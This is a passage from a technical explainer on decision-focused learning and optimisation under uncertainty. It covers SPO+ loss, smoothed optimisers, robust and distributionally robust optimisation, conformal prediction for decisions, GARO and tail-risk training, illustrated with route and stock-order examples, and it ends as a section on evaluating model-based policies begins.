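For Model A, 2ŷ − y is (12.4, 9.6), for which the best action is Route 2. The true best action is Route 1, so the gradient is +2 for Route 1's forecast and −2 for Route 2's. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers the first forecast by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. Two steps give the forecasts in the second row of the table, and four give those in the third. In real training, each step changes the model's parameters, so it also affects the forecasts for other cases.

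### When SPO+ leads to the right decision

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising SPO+ also minimises average regret under certain conditions, mainly that the costs vary continuously and their distribution is symmetric about the average. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends the result to finite data by showing how getting close to the minimum SPO+ loss also brings regret close to its minimum.

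Symmetry matters. Suppose Route 1 always costs 10, while Route 2 costs 8 on 60% of days and 20 on the other 40%, and nothing observable tells the two kinds of day apart. Route 2 costs 12.8 on average, so Route 1 is better. For D between −1 and 5, the average SPO+ loss is

0.6 × (2D + 2) + 0.4 × (10 − 2D) = 5.2 + 0.4D.

This is lowest at D = −1, where the model forecasts that Route 2 is cheaper. The planner takes it and pays an extra 2.8 a trip on average. With least squares, the model would correctly predict 12.8 and the planner would choose Route 1. Real travel times are often skewed like this because a few journeys take very long. A planner who uses SPO+ should therefore still check its regret on cases held back from training.

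Least squares has the same guarantee as SPO+ under weaker conditions. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, it predicts the exact averages, which are enough to solve a linear problem. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge that neither loss is better in principle. The case for SPO+ is that it might do better when the model is too simple, which they tested by experiment.

### Smoothing the optimiser

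Another approach keeps regret as the goal and changes the optimiser during training so that its decisions move gradually. One method adds a penalty on the squared size of the plan, so the optimiser minimises

ŷ·a + (λ/2) × ‖a‖².

With two routes, the modified optimiser splits the traffic between them. If λ is 4 and D is between −4 and 4, the share on Route 1 is 1/2 + D/8. For Model A this is 45%, and the split has a true cost of 11.1. Raising D by 1 moves another 12.5% of the traffic to Route 1 and lowers the true cost by 0.25, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to use. After training, the planner goes back to the original optimiser.

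The choice of λ is a compromise. If λ is large, the model learns to make decisions for a problem that differs from the real one. If λ is small, the flat regions return, because the whole load goes down one route as soon as the forecasts differ by more than λ.

Other methods add random noise to the forecast, run the optimiser several times and average the decisions. If each of Model A's forecasts receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the optimiser chooses Route 1 about 39% of the time, and this percentage rises smoothly with D. The optimiser can be any program, because these methods use only its answers. Mandi and colleagues note that too little noise makes the estimated gradients unstable.

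### Removing the errors that don't matter

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, show that with a smoothed optimiser the gradient of regret has a simple form. It is the ordinary prediction error with the part that can't affect the decision removed:

gradient = P × (ŷ − y).

The matrix P depends on the constraints that are binding at the current plan, such as a full warehouse or the requirement that all traffic be routed. It keeps only the errors that would shift the plan in a direction those constraints still allow, and it gives more weight to directions in which the plan shifts easily.

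With two routes that both carry traffic, the only binding constraint is that the shares add up to 1. Applying P then subtracts the average of the two errors from each error and divides the results by λ. The subtraction reduces Model B's errors, both −8, to zero, but leaves Model A's errors of 1.2 and −1.2 unchanged because they average zero. Forecasts of 5 and 3 have errors of −5 and −9, and subtracting their average of −7 leaves 2 and −2. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first forecast and raises the second, as it should, even though both are far too low.

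Calculating this requires running the optimiser once and solving a small set of linear equations. The result is exact only while the same constraints stay binding. In linear problems, the remaining signal can also be weak over large areas, so Lee and colleagues add back a controlled share of the error they removed. Their method then trains on both relevant and irrelevant errors but gives most of the weight to the relevant ones.

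### Avoiding the optimiser during training

Running the optimiser takes up most of the computing time in decision-focused learning. With 1,000 past cases and 100 rounds of training, the program has to solve 100,000 planning problems, which is impractical if each takes a minute.

Mandi and colleagues review several ways to avoid this. One is to learn the loss. For each past case, the program tries a range of forecasts near the true values, records the regret of each and fits a simple bowl-shaped function to the results. The model then trains on these functions without calling the optimiser again, although producing the sample regrets takes many runs in advance. Another method needs less computation. It stores good solutions as it finds them and trains the model to rank them in the right order. Running the optimiser for only 5% of cases to add new solutions is often enough, which saves about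 95% of the computation. For problems that require whole numbers, such as scheduling, training on an easier version that allows fractions saved much of the time in one study, with no significant loss in decision quality.

### Why plain training wins when the model is correct

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches for problems with smooth, nonlinear costs, such as stock orders. Plain estimation fits a probability model to the data in the standard way and then optimises. Integrated estimation picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on past data. Integrated estimation gives better decisions if the model is misspecified, because it looks for the best decision the model can produce. If the model is correct and there is enough data, plain estimation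 does better, in the strong sense that its chance of exceeding any given amount of regret is no higher.

Near the best decision, regret is roughly proportional to the squared error in the parameters. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, and integrated estimation both converge on the right parameters, so the method whose estimates vary less has less regret. In large samples, maximum likelihood estimates have the lowest variation possible. Integrated estimation uses the data only through the cost of the decision, so it discards some information.

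A stock order with the VN2 contest's costs (1.0 per missed sale, 0.2 per leftover) shows both results. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, and the shop must estimate the average. Plain estimation orders the average of past demand plus 0.967 standard deviations. Integrated estimation picks the average that would have made past orders cheapest, which means ordering the 83rd percentile of past demand. A percentile near the edge of the data is a noisier estimate than an average, so in large samples the integrated order has about 2.2 times the variance of the plain order, and therefore about 2.2 times the regret.

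Now suppose the bell curve is wrong, because customers want 50 units on one day in five and none on the others. Average demand is 10 and the standard deviation is 20. The plain method orders about 29 units, at an average cost of 8.8 a day, and more data won't change this. The best order is 50, which lowers the average cost to 8.0 a day. Integrated estimation reaches this order by setting the model's average to about 31, which makes that number a bad forecast of average demand, since the true figure is 10.

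Elmachtoub and colleagues also studied a method with no probability model, which picks the order that would have cost least on past data. It did worst of the three when the model used by the other two was correct, and best when that model was misspecified. Relying on a model reduces the amount of data needed if the model is right, but if it is wrong, it causes regret that persists even as more data arrives.

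### Why regret falls faster with plain training in linear problems

Hu and colleagues found a larger advantage for plain estimation in linear problems. In standard theory, both approaches have worst-case regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The worst case arises when the best and second-best actions are often nearly tied. In most real problems near-ties are rare, and regret falls faster.

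A forecast error changes the decision only when the best actions are nearly tied. If the forecasts are off by about 1/√n, the optimiser chooses wrongly only when the true costs differ by less than about 1/√n. If the gaps between the best and second-best action are spread evenly, this happens in about 1/√n of cases. Each wrong choice adds at most about 1/√n of regret, so average regret is about 1/n.

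Integrated training gains less from extra data than plain estimation does in an example from Hu and colleagues, where the planner has to find the cut-off on a feature at which the best action changes. Plain estimation uses the size of every past cost to locate the cut-off. Integrated training compares cut-offs only by the costs of the decisions they lead to, so it can't distinguish between two that lie between the same neighbouring observations. In 500 simulations with up to 2,048 observations, ten times as much data cut regret about tenfold with plain estimation but less than fivefold with integrated training. This matches the theory, in which regret shrinks in proportion to n⁻¹ for plain estimation and n^(−2/3) for integrated training, where n is the number of observations.

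This analysis assumes a correct model. Hu and colleagues agree that integrated training has the advantage when the model is misspecified, because its regret still approaches that of the best policy the model can produce. But minimising regret exactly is usually too hard, and SPO+ is the practical substitute. Its guarantee holds only for a correct model, where plain estimation should do better anyway. People most want to use SPO+ when the model is misspecified, but no comparable theorem covers that case, so the argument for using it there depends on experiments.

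Mandi and colleagues read the results of Elmachtoub and colleagues as more favourable to decision-focused learning. They expect it to do better than plain estimation in most real applications, because these involve some kind of uncertainty. This goes too far, because random noise in the costs doesn't make a model misspecified, and both theoretical results in favour of plain estimation allow for such noise. The advantage of decision-focused learning depends on the model's shape being wrong in places that affect the decision.

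### Simulated benchmarks

Most comparisons use a test that Elmachtoub and Grigas designed. A traveller crosses a grid of 25 junctions and 40 roads, and a linear model predicts the cost of each road from five features. The true costs are a polynomial in those features, so the linear model is correct at degree 1 and becomes more misspecified as the degree rises to 8.

At degrees 1 and 2, least squares and SPO+ did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. It also beat a random forest, a flexible model that can fit curves, at those degrees with 100 or 1,000 training cases, but with 5,000 the random forest did about as well. In a similar simulation of investment in 50 assets, SPO+ had a clear advantage only when the model was more severely misspecified.

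In Hu and colleagues' simulated road grid, the linear model did better with SPO+ than with least squares, but its regret could still be high. A flexible model trained in the ordinary way did almost as well as a model with the correct formula, and better than the same flexible model trained with SPO+. A planner with enough data may therefore gain more from a more flexible model than from a different loss.

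Mandi and colleagues compared plain training with ten decision-focused methods and got similar results on the grid. Plain training had the lowest regret at degree 1, tied for lowest with SPO+ at degree 2 and fell behind at higher degrees. On the investment problem, SPO+ did slightly better than plain training except at degree 1, while four other decision-focused methods did worse than plain training. Mandi and colleagues suspect that those four, which were designed for linear constraints, can't handle the curved limit on risk.

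Flexible models don't always remove the need for decision-focused learning. In another test, a neural network used terrain maps from the game Warcraft II to predict how hard each square was to cross, and the optimiser then found the easiest path. Although the network could represent complicated relationships, plain training did significantly worse than the decision-focused methods that could be run. Two others needed too much computation to run on this problem.

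A more recent comparison by Lee and colleagues (2026) includes the grid and a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set from 100 items within a weight limit. Each method trained a linear model on 1,000 cases. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best possible total.

| Problem | Plain training | SPO+ | Lee and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, degree 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
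| Grid, degree 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| Grid, degree 8 | 15.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Knapsack, degree 2 | 0.35% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | 2.3% | 0.76% | 0.44% |

At degree 2, the three methods' regrets are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. At degree 8, decision-focused training cuts regret by more than two-thirds on the grid, and SPO+ and the new method differ by much less than the variation between the five runs. Another decision-focused method had a regret of 14.8%, hardly better than plain training, so the choice of method can matter more than the choice between decision-focused and plain training.

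These costs contained no noise, which favours methods that need a clear signal. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the costs at degree 8 by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, regret on the grid rose to 20.7% for plain training and 10.4% for their method. Plain training's regret was then about twice that of their method, down from 3.6 times without noise.

Plain training took 6 to 9 seconds on the grid, the new method took 23 to 38, and SPO+ took 42 to 49. On the knapsack problem, SPO+ reached the 600-second limit at every degree. These times are short because the problems are small, but a planner with thousands of roads or products might expect similar ratios.

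### Evidence from real data

Evidence from outside simulations is more limited. Lee and colleagues tested their method on shares in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, with data from 2010 to 2024. Regret was 85.4%, compared with 90.8% for plain training, but it varied by about 7 points between the five runs. The method's portfolios also averaged a better ratio of return to risk, 1.44 against 0.92, with a variation of 0.47. All the runs used the same market history, so even a consistent advantage might not hold in other years.

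Mandi and colleagues describe a project on delivery routes in which decision-focused learning had no advantage. The researchers attribute this to having fewer than 200 training cases. Elmachtoub and Grigas also suspect that SPO+ can overfit when data are scarce and noisy. Choosing the parameters with the lowest regret on past cases favours parameters that did well on them by luck, just as the optimiser's curse favours lucky options.

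In *Nature*, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe the most prominent field test, which concerned the distribution of medicines in Sierra Leone. They weighted each training case by how much an error in it would affect the decision, instead of putting an optimiser inside the training loop. Suppose one clinic will receive more than it needs under any sensible plan, while another may run out. An error of 10 units in the first clinic's forecast does no harm, but the same error in the second could leave 10 patients without medicine, so the second case gets a much larger weight. Many standard learning methods accept such weights, so the approach is much easier to apply than a new loss function.

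After a rollout in five districts, consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19%. With so few districts, a late delivery or a disease outbreak in one of them can noticeably change the result, so the estimate is better evidence that the system helped than of exactly how much it helped.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of decision-aware training. The districts received a complete system, with a forecasting model, an optimiser and the data to run them. An ordinary forecast combined with the same optimiser might have achieved most of the gain. Testing this would have required giving some districts the same system with an unweighted forecast.

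### When the decision changes

Decision-focused learning trains the model for one optimisation problem, so its forecasts can lead to poor decisions if that problem changes. Suppose a third route, with a true cost of 30, is added to the two that cost 10 and 12, and a model trained with SPO+ forecasts costs of 10, 40 and 20. Its SPO+ loss is zero, because the forecast cost of each worse route exceeds that of Route 1 by at least half the true difference. But if Route 1 closes, the optimiser will choose the third route, at a cost of 30 instead of 12. Training on squared error would have penalised the forecast of 40.

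Lee and colleagues found this problem when they trained models at degree 8 and then changed the constraints without retraining. When they moved the start and end points of the grid, the existing decision-focused methods became much worse, while plain training was the most robust. Plain training was also the most robust when they allowed investors to bet against shares. When they reduced the weight limit in the knapsack problem, plain training lost more performance than their method, possibly because the ranking of items by value remained useful under the new limit. Their method was more robust than the other decision-focused methods in all three tests.

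Developers can train a model for several decisions at once. Mandi and colleagues describe a study in which this worked, especially with little data, but the decisions still had to be specified in advance. A firm that often changes its depots, suppliers or spending limits may do better with accurate forecasts of everything.

The forecasts may also be useless for other purposes. Doubling every forecast doesn't affect regret, so training only on regret doesn't correct errors in the overall level. A firm couldn't use such forecasts to set a budget or promise a delivery time, and it could no longer compare forecasts with outcomes to check whether the system was working.

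Most methods also assume that the planner knows the constraints. If the model has to predict a limit, such as how many parcels a warehouse can dispatch, the resulting plan may be impossible to carry out. Regret then has to include the cost of repairing the plan, and the planner must specify that cost before training.

### When the records are incomplete or out of date

Training on regret, like monitoring it, requires knowing how the actions not taken would have turned out, which hospital or hotel records don't show. Hu and colleagues list learning from such partial records as an open problem. Some decision-focused methods can learn from examples of the best action instead of costs, but if the examples are what people did in the past, the model will learn to repeat their mistakes.

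Filling in the missing outcomes with another model's predictions doesn't solve this. If that model predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, as the pneumonia models did, sending them home will appear to have low regret, and training for the decision will reinforce the mistake.

Decision-focused learning also doesn't protect against a change in conditions. It lowers average regret on past cases by concentrating on the errors that mattered in them. If prices or traffic change so that the close choices are now between different options, the model may be least accurate about those options. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee accuracy there either, but its objective doesn't give those options less weight. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) adds protection against uncertain costs to the SPO loss and sets out conditions that must hold before the extra caution can improve on the original.

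## How can a decision take prediction uncertainty into account?

Decision-focused learning usually gives the optimiser a single forecast, with no indication of how far off it might be. Suppose a traveller can take Route A, forecast at 30 minutes, give or take 20, or Route B, forecast at 35 minutes, give or take 3. Route A is better for a traveller who cares only about the average time over many trips, but one who must not be late should take Route B, even though it takes 5 minutes longer on average.

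The width of the range matters to the second traveller because being late carries a penalty beyond the extra travel time. Suppose a train leaves in 40 minutes, and Route A is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 minutes. The traveller will then miss the train 25% of the time on Route A and never on Route B. If missing it is as bad as losing L minutes, the average loss is 30 + 0.25L minutes on Route A and 35 minutes on Route B, so Route B is better whenever L is above 20. Without the train, only travel time matters, so the problem is linear and the averages are enough to choose a route.

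### Averaging over possible outcomes

Stochastic optimisation replaces the single forecast with a probability distribution for the unknown quantity y, given the features x. It then chooses

the allowed action a with the lowest average of C(a, y), given x.

If the distribution is right, no other rule based on the same features has a lower average cost. The planner can get the distribution from a model or use the outcomes of similar past cases directly. Bertsimas and Kallus proposed the second approach, which chooses the action that minimises

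w₁(x) × C(a, y₁) + w₂(x) × C(a, y₂) + … + wₙ(x) × C(a, yₙ).

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i, and the weight wᵢ(x) is larger when that case is more like the present one. The simplest version gives equal weight to the few most similar cases and none to the rest. Suppose missing the train is as bad as losing 60 minutes, and the five past mornings most like today went as follows.

| | Travel times (minutes) | Average time | Trains missed | Average cost |
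| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | 12, 20, 28, 42, 48 | 30 | 2 of 5 | 54 |
| Route B | 33, 34, 35, 36, 37 | 35 | 0 of 5 | 35 |

As the number of records grows, the average cost of the chosen action approaches the lowest achievable under fairly general conditions. With few records, the planner has to compromise between averaging over five mornings, which is noisy, and averaging over fifty, which would include mornings unlike today. The optimiser's curse also applies, so the chosen action tends to do worse than it did on the cases used to choose it.

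### Planning for the worst value in a range

Robust optimisation needs no probabilities, only an uncertainty set U that should contain the true value. It chooses

the allowed action a with the smallest (maximum of C(a, y) over all y in U).

V denotes this smallest worst-case cost. If the true value is in U, the robust action costs at most V, and no other action has a better guarantee over U. Route A could take 50 minutes and Route B at most 38, so the robust choice is Route B and V is 38 minutes. The same idea applies to uncertain limits. A warehouse that may be able to dispatch either 80 or 120 parcels would promise only 80.

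For linear problems the worst case is easy to calculate. If U contains every list of costs within a distance γ of the forecast ŷ, the worst-case cost of a plan a is

ŷ·a + γ × ‖a‖.

The robust optimiser therefore penalises concentrated plans more. Sending all the parcels by one route gives ‖a‖ = 1, while splitting them equally between two gives 0.71.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Suppose each of the ten roads on a route could take 3 minutes longer than forecast. A box-shaped set treats the roads separately, so the worst case is a delay of 30 minutes. A "budget" set limits the total delay, for example to 9 minutes, which is more realistic if the roads are rarely all slow at once.

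### Planning for a wrong distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise between these two methods. It starts from an estimated distribution but protects against every distribution within a distance γ of it, often measured by earth mover's distance. It chooses

the allowed action a with the smallest (maximum average of C(a, y) over those distributions).

If the true distribution is within γ of the estimate, the average cost will be no higher than this worst average.

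In the table above, suppose γ is 1 minute and the traveller misses the train if the trip takes 40 minutes or more. In the worst distribution for Route B, the 37-minute morning and half of the 36-minute one move to 40 minutes. The traveller then misses the train 30% of the time, and the average cost rises from 35 to 54. Route A's next slowest morning is 12 minutes short of the deadline, so moving it uses more of the allowance, and the route's average cost rises only from 54 to 60. Route B is still better, but its advantage falls from 19 to 6 because its usual times are close to the deadline.

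The worst average can also be useless. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the example of locating a hub when customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. Moving 1% of customers from the hub to a point 100 km away uses 1 km of earth mover's distance and adds 100 to the average squared distance. Moving 0.1% of them 1,000 km uses the same 1 km but adds 1,000. If nothing limits where customers can be, the worst average is therefore infinite for any γ above zero.

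### Building a set with guaranteed coverage

Robust optimisation leaves open how large the set should be. Conformal prediction answers this by measuring the errors of a finished model on cases it did not learn from. It works with any model, including one whose internal workings nobody understands. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, describe the usual version, which takes four steps:

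1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to n further cases, called calibration cases, and record a score for each, such as the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take number (n + 1) × α, rounded up, where α is the target coverage.
4. For a new case, include every value whose score would be no larger than that one.

With 19 calibration errors and a 90% target, the planner takes the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If this error is 3 minutes and the forecast for Route B is 35 minutes, the range is 32 to 38 minutes.

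The proof is by counting. If the 19 calibration trips and the new trip are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new trip's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 errors. It falls within the range if its rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve and the model doesn't have to be good, although a poor model will have a wide range. With a target above 95%, the range would be infinite, because the rule would use the 20th smallest calibration error and there are only 19.

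The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration cases, so an unlucky set can give a range that is too narrow. With only 19 independent cases, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. With 1,000 cases, the coverage is typically within about 1 percentage point of the target.

### From coverage to a bound on cost

If a set of possible values contains the true value at least 90% of the time, and the planner chooses an action that costs no more than V for every value in the set, then that action will cost no more than V at least 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any action chosen before the outcome is known, and they prove the same guarantee for limits the action must meet.

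The set has to cover all the unknown quantities together. For the two routes, the score could be the larger of Route A's error divided by 20 and Route B's error divided by 3. If the 18th smallest score is 1.1, the ranges are 8 to 52 minutes for Route A and 31.7 to 38.3 minutes for Route B. The robust choice is Route B, and the trip will take at most 38.3 minutes with at least 90% probability.

Separate ranges for each route don't give this guarantee, because the optimiser tends to choose a route whose forecast is too low. Suppose ten routes take equally long, and their forecasts have independent bell-curve errors of the same size. Each route has a 5% chance of taking longer than the top of its 90% range. But the route with the lowest forecast has a 40% chance, because it exceeds its range whenever any of the ten routes does.

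A more accurate forecast allows a tighter guarantee. The guaranteed time is the lowest upper limit among the routes, so it can't exceed the upper limit of the route that turns out to be quickest. That limit is above the route's true time by at most twice the route's margin. Halving every margin therefore halves the bound on how far the guaranteed time can exceed the best possible time. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for a wider class of problems, in which the effect of the margin also depends on how sensitive the costs and limits are to errors.

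### A test on grocery orders

Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on 97 days of data from Dingdong Maicai, an online grocer in China, covering 50,000 combinations of shop and product. They trained a neural network on the first 90 days to forecast demand for the last seven. From that final week, they kept about 7,000 fairly stable combinations, used 500 as test cases and calibrated on the rest. For each test case, the optimiser planned a week of deliveries in advance, accounting for the costs of buying, storing and running out of stock.

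At 90% coverage, the best conformal plan cost 7.7% less than the plan based on the forecast alone, 20% less than a robust plan based on similar past cases, and 27% less than a robust plan that ignored the features. The budget-shaped set gave the lowest cost of the three shapes at every coverage level. Widening the set where a second model expected larger errors did not consistently help, possibly because the second model made its own errors.

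The 7.7% figure warrants some caution. To imitate disturbances, the researchers multiplied actual demand in the test cases by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4. This raised demand by 10% on average, which favours any method that orders more than the forecast. The calibration and test cases also came from the same week, so the result shows that the method works for other shops and products, but not whether it works in later weeks.

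### Does robust optimisation pay too much for safety?

Like the pessimistic rules for choosing designs, robust optimisation can reject good options because of unlikely dangers. Zhao and colleagues compared several uncertainty sets at a 90% target in a simulated knapsack problem. A robust method that ignored the features needed such a large set that it never chose any items. The conformal sets gave average values between 1,293 and 1,311, compared with 1,311 for the ordinary forecast. They therefore lost little or no value, but their only advantage in this linear problem was the guarantee.

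Kurtz and van Parys found a more basic difficulty in a version where the planner must meet a minimum total weight at the lowest cost. They used 50 items with uncertain costs, five problems and five datasets of 5,000 observations each. The robust plans that best balanced average and worst-case cost came from very small uncertainty sets. These sets contained none of the training or test observations, so the plans' formal guarantees did not apply to any of them.

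This happens because there are 50 unknown costs. If the costs follow a bell curve, an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the possible lists of costs extends 7.9 standard deviations in every direction, so the robust optimiser scores each plan by its average cost plus 7.9 standard deviations. But the cost of a plan fixed in advance is less than 1.3 standard deviations above its average 90% of the time. The ellipsoid is so large because it has to contain all 50 costs at once, while the planner pays only their weighted sum.

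A planner can therefore tune the size of the set on held-out cases, as Szabłowski tuned the safety buffer for stock. This gives up the set's guarantee, but the planner can get one on total cost by choosing the final policy first and then applying conformal prediction to its cost. Suppose that in 19 new cases, the 18th smallest overrun (actual minus predicted cost) is 4. The next case will then cost no more than 4 above its prediction at least 90% of the time, provided it is exchangeable with those 19.

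### Predictions without reliable error margins

Neural networks are often accurate, but the error limits that researchers can prove for them are usually far too wide to use. A planner who has no calibration cases either doesn't know which size of set to choose. Kurtz and van Parys propose choosing an action that does fairly well for every size. They define the adversarial regret of an action a at error size γ as

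(worst-case cost of a for errors up to γ) − (lowest worst-case cost of any action for errors up to γ).

Globalised adversarial regret optimisation (GARO) minimises the largest regret over all sizes γ, where regret is the extra worst-case cost of not having known γ in advance.

Suppose a firm can split its parcels between Routes A and B, and prediction errors can add up to 20 minutes to Route A and up to 3 minutes to Route B. Route A then takes between 30 minutes and a worst case of 50, and Route B between 35 and a worst case of 38.

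| Plan | Share on Route A | Adversarial regret if forecasts are exact | Adversarial regret at the full margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the averages | 100% | 0 | 12 |
| Robust at the full margins | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| GARO | 29% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For any error size in this range, GARO's plan has a worst-case average time per parcel at most 3.5 minutes above the lowest worst-case average any plan could achieve. The guarantee involves no probabilities. It may also be weak, since in some problems no single plan does well at every error size.

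In the 50-item problem with bell-curve costs, most versions of GARO balanced average and worst-case cost better than the other methods. When a few costs were extremely high, the results depended on a setting that controls how much regret the method allows as errors grow. One value gave nearly the lowest worst-case cost, while others gave nearly the lowest average cost but a higher worst-case cost than most other methods. Users of GARO therefore still have to decide how cautious to be, even though they don't have to choose a set size. GARO took about 6 seconds in the bell-curve tests, while the other methods took about a second or less.

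Some managers would rather state a target than a probability or an error size. Robust satisficing lets them set a limit on, say, cost or travel time, then picks the action that exceeds it by the least per unit of forecast error. With a target of 40 minutes, it picks Route B, which meets the target throughout its range. Zhao and colleagues, and Kurtz and van Parys, show that under certain conditions this action is also the robust choice for some size of set, so setting a target is another way to choose the same level of caution.

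### Training against the worst regrets

All these methods give the optimiser a harder problem each time it makes a decision. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, move the caution into training, so that the finished system still uses a single forecast and an ordinary optimiser. Instead of average regret, they minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average regret in the worst 10% of cases. For a threshold η, it is

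CVaR = minimum over η of {η + (1/0.1) × average of max(0, regret − η)}.

The best η is the 90th percentile of regret. In training, the SPO+ loss stands in for regret, and each case's gradient is multiplied by the weight

1/(1 + e^(−β × (loss/η − 1))).

If β is 10, a case's weight is 0.5 when its loss equals η, below 0.01 when its loss is half of η, and 0.99 when its loss is 50% above η. The model therefore learns mostly from the cases that led to the worst decisions.

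The researchers tested this on simulated data, with 800 cases for training, 200 for tuning and 1,000 for testing, and repeated each test five times. They made some roads, items and shares usually attractive but very poor in about a fifth of cases. The table shows the average regret in the worst 10% of test cases.

| Problem | Plain training | SPO+ | Reweighted SPO+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
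| Knapsack | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Reweighting more than halved the worst regrets of SPO+ on the first two problems. On the shortest path, its gain over plain training was smaller than the variation between the five runs. The roads' costs were also skewed as in the earlier example where SPO+ chose the worse route on average, so reweighting may have partly corrected that fault. Reweighting made no difference to SPO+'s results on standard data without these rare bad cases.

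A decision with low tail regret can still be risky. Mandi and colleagues give an example with two roads. One always takes 30 minutes, and the other takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 minutes on the rest, when a fast tunnel is open. The steady road has a tail regret of 25 minutes, the time the tunnel would have saved on the days it was open, while the tunnel road has a tail regret of 10 minutes. Minimising tail regret therefore selects the tunnel road, even though it is slower on 90% of days and averages 36.5 minutes. A traveller who must not be late should instead minimise the tail of the travel time, which selects the steady road.

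### When coverage fails in the cases that matter

A range that contains the true value 90% of the time overall can do so much less often in an important group of cases. Suppose 80% of days are dry, and a range contains the true travel time on every dry day but on only half of the wet ones. Its overall coverage is 90%, but it is too unreliable on wet days for an ambulance service that is busiest in the rain. Zhao and colleagues point out that no useful method can guarantee the target coverage for every possible value of the features without further assumptions.

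Planners can still get the guarantee for a few groups if they choose the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. Nineteen wet-day errors are enough for a 90% range on wet days, though the actual coverage may vary a good deal. The groups soon become too small when there are many features. Zhao and colleagues' version gives more weight to calibration cases similar to the new one, but its coverage for a particular case is approximate and it works best with few features.

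Tail-risk training has a similar limitation. It pools all cases to find the worst 10%, and those cases may come mainly from a few difficult situations. Suppose regret is 20 on the one morning in ten when it snows and zero on the others. The pooled tail regret is 20. Calculating tail regret separately for each type of weather and then averaging over all mornings gives 2. Mandi and colleagues prove that the pooled figure is never lower than this average, so reducing the pooled figure limits the average tail regret but not the tail regret in every situation.

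### When conditions change

A conformal guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose a bridge closes and every trip takes 10 minutes longer. If the errors used to follow a bell curve around zero and the 90% margin was 6 minutes, coverage falls to about 14%. The robust plan will look as safe as before, because its guarantee was calculated from the old errors.

The remedies are similar to those for the forecast itself. If only the mix of cases has changed, the planner can reweight the calibration errors to match the new mix. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, the planner needs errors from after the change, and 19 new trips would be enough to set a new 90% margin. Distributionally robust optimisation protects against a shift smaller than γ, but past data can't show how far conditions will move. GARO depends less on past data because its guarantee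 covers a range of error sizes, although someone still has to choose the largest size in that range.

### Paying for better information

Reducing the uncertainty is sometimes easier than protecting against it. For linear problems, Liu's distance rule can also be used to calculate how much data to collect. If two routes take an average of 30 and 35 minutes, these times are 5/√2, or about 3.5, from the nearest point where the best route changes, so the margin of error has to fall below 3.5 to settle the choice. If 25 recorded trips on each route leave a margin of 4, and the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, about 32 trips on each route are enough.

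When a planner has several plausible models, large disagreements between them aren't always worth resolving. Suppose two models forecast the costs of two routes in each of two districts. In the first district, the forecasts are (10, 12) and (20, 24), so the same route is cheaper under both models. In the second, the forecasts are (10, 12) and (12, 10). These are closer together, but the cheaper route depends on the model, so new data would be more useful there. Liu describes a method by Wan and colleagues that finds cases like the second with little computation, by comparing only the directions of the forecasts, not their overall size.

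Data collected this way is not a random sample, so fitting a model to it requires corrections such as reweighting, as Liu notes. For the same reason, a planner should keep a separate random sample for conformal calibration.

A distance rule doesn't show whether the data is worth its price. If the average times were 30 and 30.5 minutes, the same calculation would require 3,200 trips on each route, and all that effort would save at most half a minute a trip. The value of information is

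(average cost of the best action without it) − (average cost when the decision-maker can choose after seeing it).

It is zero if no possible result would change the action. Suppose a traffic report gives Route A's exact time before departure, and Route A is again equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 minutes. The traveller takes Route A when the report is below 35 minutes, which happens 62.5% of the time, and Route B otherwise. The average trip is then

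0.625 × 22.5 + 0.375 × 35 = 27.2 minutes.

For the traveller who cares only about the average, the report saves 2.8 minutes compared with always taking Route A. It saves 7.8 minutes for the traveller who must catch the train, because without it they would take the slower Route B every day as a precaution. The report is worth buying if it costs less than the time saved is worth to the traveller.

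## How can one tell whether model-based decisions are better?

A forecast can be checked against the true value once that value is known. A policy is harder to check because it often recommends actions that nobody took. If a refugee was settled in Denver and a new policy would have chosen Dallas, the records don't show whether that person would have found work in Dallas.

Researchers usually fill this gap with predictions, an approach known as model-based evaluation. Write π(x) for the action the policy chooses for a person with features x, and f̂(x, a) for the predicted outcome of action a. Then

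model-based estimate = average of f̂(x, π(x)) over past cases.

Often f̂ is the same model that the optimiser used to choose the actions, so the optimiser's curse inflates the estimate.

### A survey of published evaluations

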